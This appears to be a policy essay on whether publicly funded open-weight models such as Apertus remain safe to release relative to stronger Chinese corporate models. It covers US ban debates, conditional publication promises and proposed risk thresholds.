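The defence holds only if stronger corporate models remain available, and most of the strongest are Chinese. In August 2026, President Xi Jinping's government had not settled its policy on them. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi had called in July for both more openness and more security and control. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further, describing China as moving towards closing its most capable models and limiting them to approved users. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Chinese officials have considered restricting foreign access. It also mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

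American policy may also slow new releases. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made it harder for competitors to train models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

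None of this has stopped companies from releasing open models yet. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If the releases did stop, the baseline would stop rising, but it would not fall back to its level before those releases, because people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

Public developers would then have a fixed target. Suppose companies release no more open models after December 2026, when their best ones are four months behind the frontier, and public models stay two years behind it, as one practitioner estimated for the first Apertus. Public models would then match the best corporate open model roughly 20 months later, around August 2028. They might take longer, because European teams borrow from corporate open models and would have fewer new ones to borrow from.

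The largest models could also become harder to find. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, so many fewer people will have kept a copy of it than of a 14-gigabyte Qwen model. If the main hosting sites removed Kimi, a professional group could probably still get it, but a newcomer might have to use a weaker model.

### If public models catch up

A public model could also become the leading open model through its own progress. The Swiss team plans Apertus 2.0 for 2027, and OpenEuroLLM is working on a model with 32 billion parameters. If OpenEuroLLM trained that model on 10 trillion tokens, as it did Prelude, training would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what Apertus 70B took. Such a model is very unlikely to overtake Kimi in general ability.

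OpenEuroLLM's model might compete with smaller corporate models. At four bits per parameter, it would need about 16 gigabytes of memory and Qwen3.8 27B would need 14, so both would run on the same gaming computers. OpenEuroLLM should therefore test its model against Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, as well as Kimi, before releasing it. A publicly funded model could overtake its rivals on one dangerous task while remaining well behind on most others.

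Because test scores are uncertain, a developer that waits until its public model is clearly ahead would act too late. It could instead decide in advance to treat the model as leading once it scores within, say, five points of the best corporate open model of similar size on a dangerous task. The right margin depends on how much the test's results vary and how severe the harm could be.

Public models could also gain on corporate ones because companies deliberately weaken their own. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other companies might do the same with biology data. A public model trained on unfiltered data could then contain more dangerous knowledge than the newest corporate models. Anyone who had kept older corporate models could still use them, which would limit the added risk, but the public developer would have less reason to claim that leaving its data unfiltered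 was harmless.

### The American debate over Kimi K3

Third, legal limits on Chinese models could change the comparison. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 prompted debate about such limits in the United States. On 20 July, before Moonshot had published the weights, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reported that officials were again considering a ban on cybersecurity grounds. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes softer options, including limits on government purchasing and official security warnings. On 27 July, Moonshot released the weights for anyone to copy and modify (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*).

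Most of the American industry opposed restrictions. According to Just Security, 179 AI companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Smaller developers said they could not afford the leading closed models. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposes a general ban on open weights but wants the government to act against distillation by Chinese companies.

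Supporters of restrictions point to attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is only one case, but it fits the defence's second premise, since the attacker used a corporate open model rather than a weaker public one.

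The United States has so far restricted some uses of Chinese models without banning them. A defence bill ordered the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the government had not responded to the accusations of distillation by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with listed companies. Z.AI is on that list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. On 20 November, the House committees made 12 recommendations, which do not have the force of law. They include an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

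A full American ban would affect law-abiding users much more than people who already hold copies. The table shows the best downloadable model for four kinds of user, with its score on the Intelligence Index in November:

| User | Now | After an American ban on Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| American company that obeys the law | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Inkling 2 Small (31) |
| Criminal group that already has Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) |
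| American criminal without a copy | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Kimi from a foreign or unofficial source, otherwise Inkling 2 Small (31) |
| Foreign government | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46), unless its suppliers also stop |

It is disputed whether a ban would stop an American criminal who doesn't already have a copy. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would work better than its opponents think, because people download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the government can reach the companies behind both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. These measures would hinder beginners most and do little to stop a group that has its own hardware and a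 foreign source for the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee itself notes that people can adapt and rename a model after downloading it once.

A ban could therefore improve the case for public models. Law-abiding American companies would lose their best alternative, so a public model could help them more, while most serious criminals would still have access to Kimi. The improvement would be modest, because American models such as Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open would remain legal and are probably well ahead of Apertus. It would be larger for an organisation that could use neither Chinese models nor models with undocumented training data.

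### Whether a promise of openness covers later models

Public developers present openness as part of what they offer. The Canton of Ticino and the newsroom in Basel can rely on Apertus partly because they expect to be able to run future versions themselves. However, if the Swiss team justified its openness on the grounds that corporate models are stronger, that justification would no longer apply to any version that overtook those models.

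Past releases do not legally force a developer to publish the next model. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people keep using the existing Apertus weights but does not cover later models. Companies decide case by case. Alibaba, for example, publishes some Qwen models and sells access to others. A public developer may find this harder because its funding agreement could require publication, taxpayers may feel they own what they have paid for, and users may have built systems around an expected update.

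A developer can avoid the problem by stating the condition in advance. It could promise to publish every model that trails the best corporate open models on a list of dangerous tasks, and to decide separately about any model that does not. Users would find this less useful than an unconditional promise, but they would know which results could delay a release. The developer should make the promise before training ends, because a team that has spent years and millions of euros on a model will be under pressure to interpret doubtful results favourably.

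Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, so delay keeps both choices available. They describe how Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as an online service, and finally published the weights. The delay gave defenders some time but did not keep the capability from attackers, since GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model on cyber tasks in October.

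Companies that withhold only some of their models usually withhold the largest. For Apertus, the small version could be the one to withhold, because only the small version outscored a corporate rival of its size on hazardous knowledge. A conditional promise should therefore apply to each size separately.

### Three proposed remedies

A fixed baseline, an absolute limit and a rule for repeating tests each address a different weakness of marginal risk. The table applies them to the ten releases that each raise total risk by 5%, and to a model that trails on everything:

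| Rule | Ten releases that each add 5% | A model that trails on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the best current model only | Allows all ten | Allows it |
| Fixed baseline, with a limit of 30% above it | Stops the sixth | May block it without preventing any harm |
| Absolute limit on dangerous capability | Stops any model above the limit | Allows it unless it exceeds the limit |
| Repeated tests after important changes | Finds each increase but does not limit the total | Allows it, but checks again |

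A fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates across releases. If every developer compared its models with the tools of 2023, the tenth release would show the whole 63% increase. But using a fixed baseline to judge single releases would attribute to Apertus abilities that Kimi had already made available, so it works better as a warning about the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A university can easily state its baseline, but preparing to reduce the total risk falls mainly to governments, which could, for example, require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

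An absolute limit prevents a race to the bottom because it stays the same when a competitor behaves badly. Tse and colleagues propose suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for harms such as biological or cyber attacks. They would set the limits lower for open weights than for closed models, since users can remove the safeguards. They would also consider how well society can defend itself, so a capability that is too dangerous today might become acceptable after defences improve.

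An absolute limit disadvantages developers whose models reach it late. If Kimi exceeded the limit in 2027 and Apertus in 2029, withholding Apertus would deprive its users of the model while preventing little misuse. That would do more harm than good if the risk were fraud or spam, but it may be justified for biological weapons, where comparisons between models are least reliable and a single mistake could kill many people. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that no agreed limits for open-weight models exist yet, so a public developer would have to set its own or adopt a company's.

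Tse and colleagues advise developers to test a model again after any important change to its training data, fine-tuning, architecture, ability to use tools or release method. Apertus 1.5 would have met several of these conditions, since it added images, audio and optional reasoning to the first version.

All five triggers concern the developer's own model. The comparison can change even when that model stays the same, so a public developer that relies on marginal risk also needs triggers based on outside events. It should compare again if the strongest corporate models of similar size become hard to obtain, if companies start removing dangerous knowledge from theirs, or if cheaper hardware lets new users run its model. Tse and colleagues recommend a periodic review of whether the trend in capabilities has shifted the right threshold for release, but don't specify events that should prompt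 one.

If the comparison with corporate models failed to hold up after the release of Apertus 2.0, the Swiss team could warn users, take down its official copies and change its plans for the next version, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Before releasing the model, the team should therefore check the current rankings and also ask whether Apertus 2.0 would still have been safe to publish if no stronger corporate model appeared for several years.
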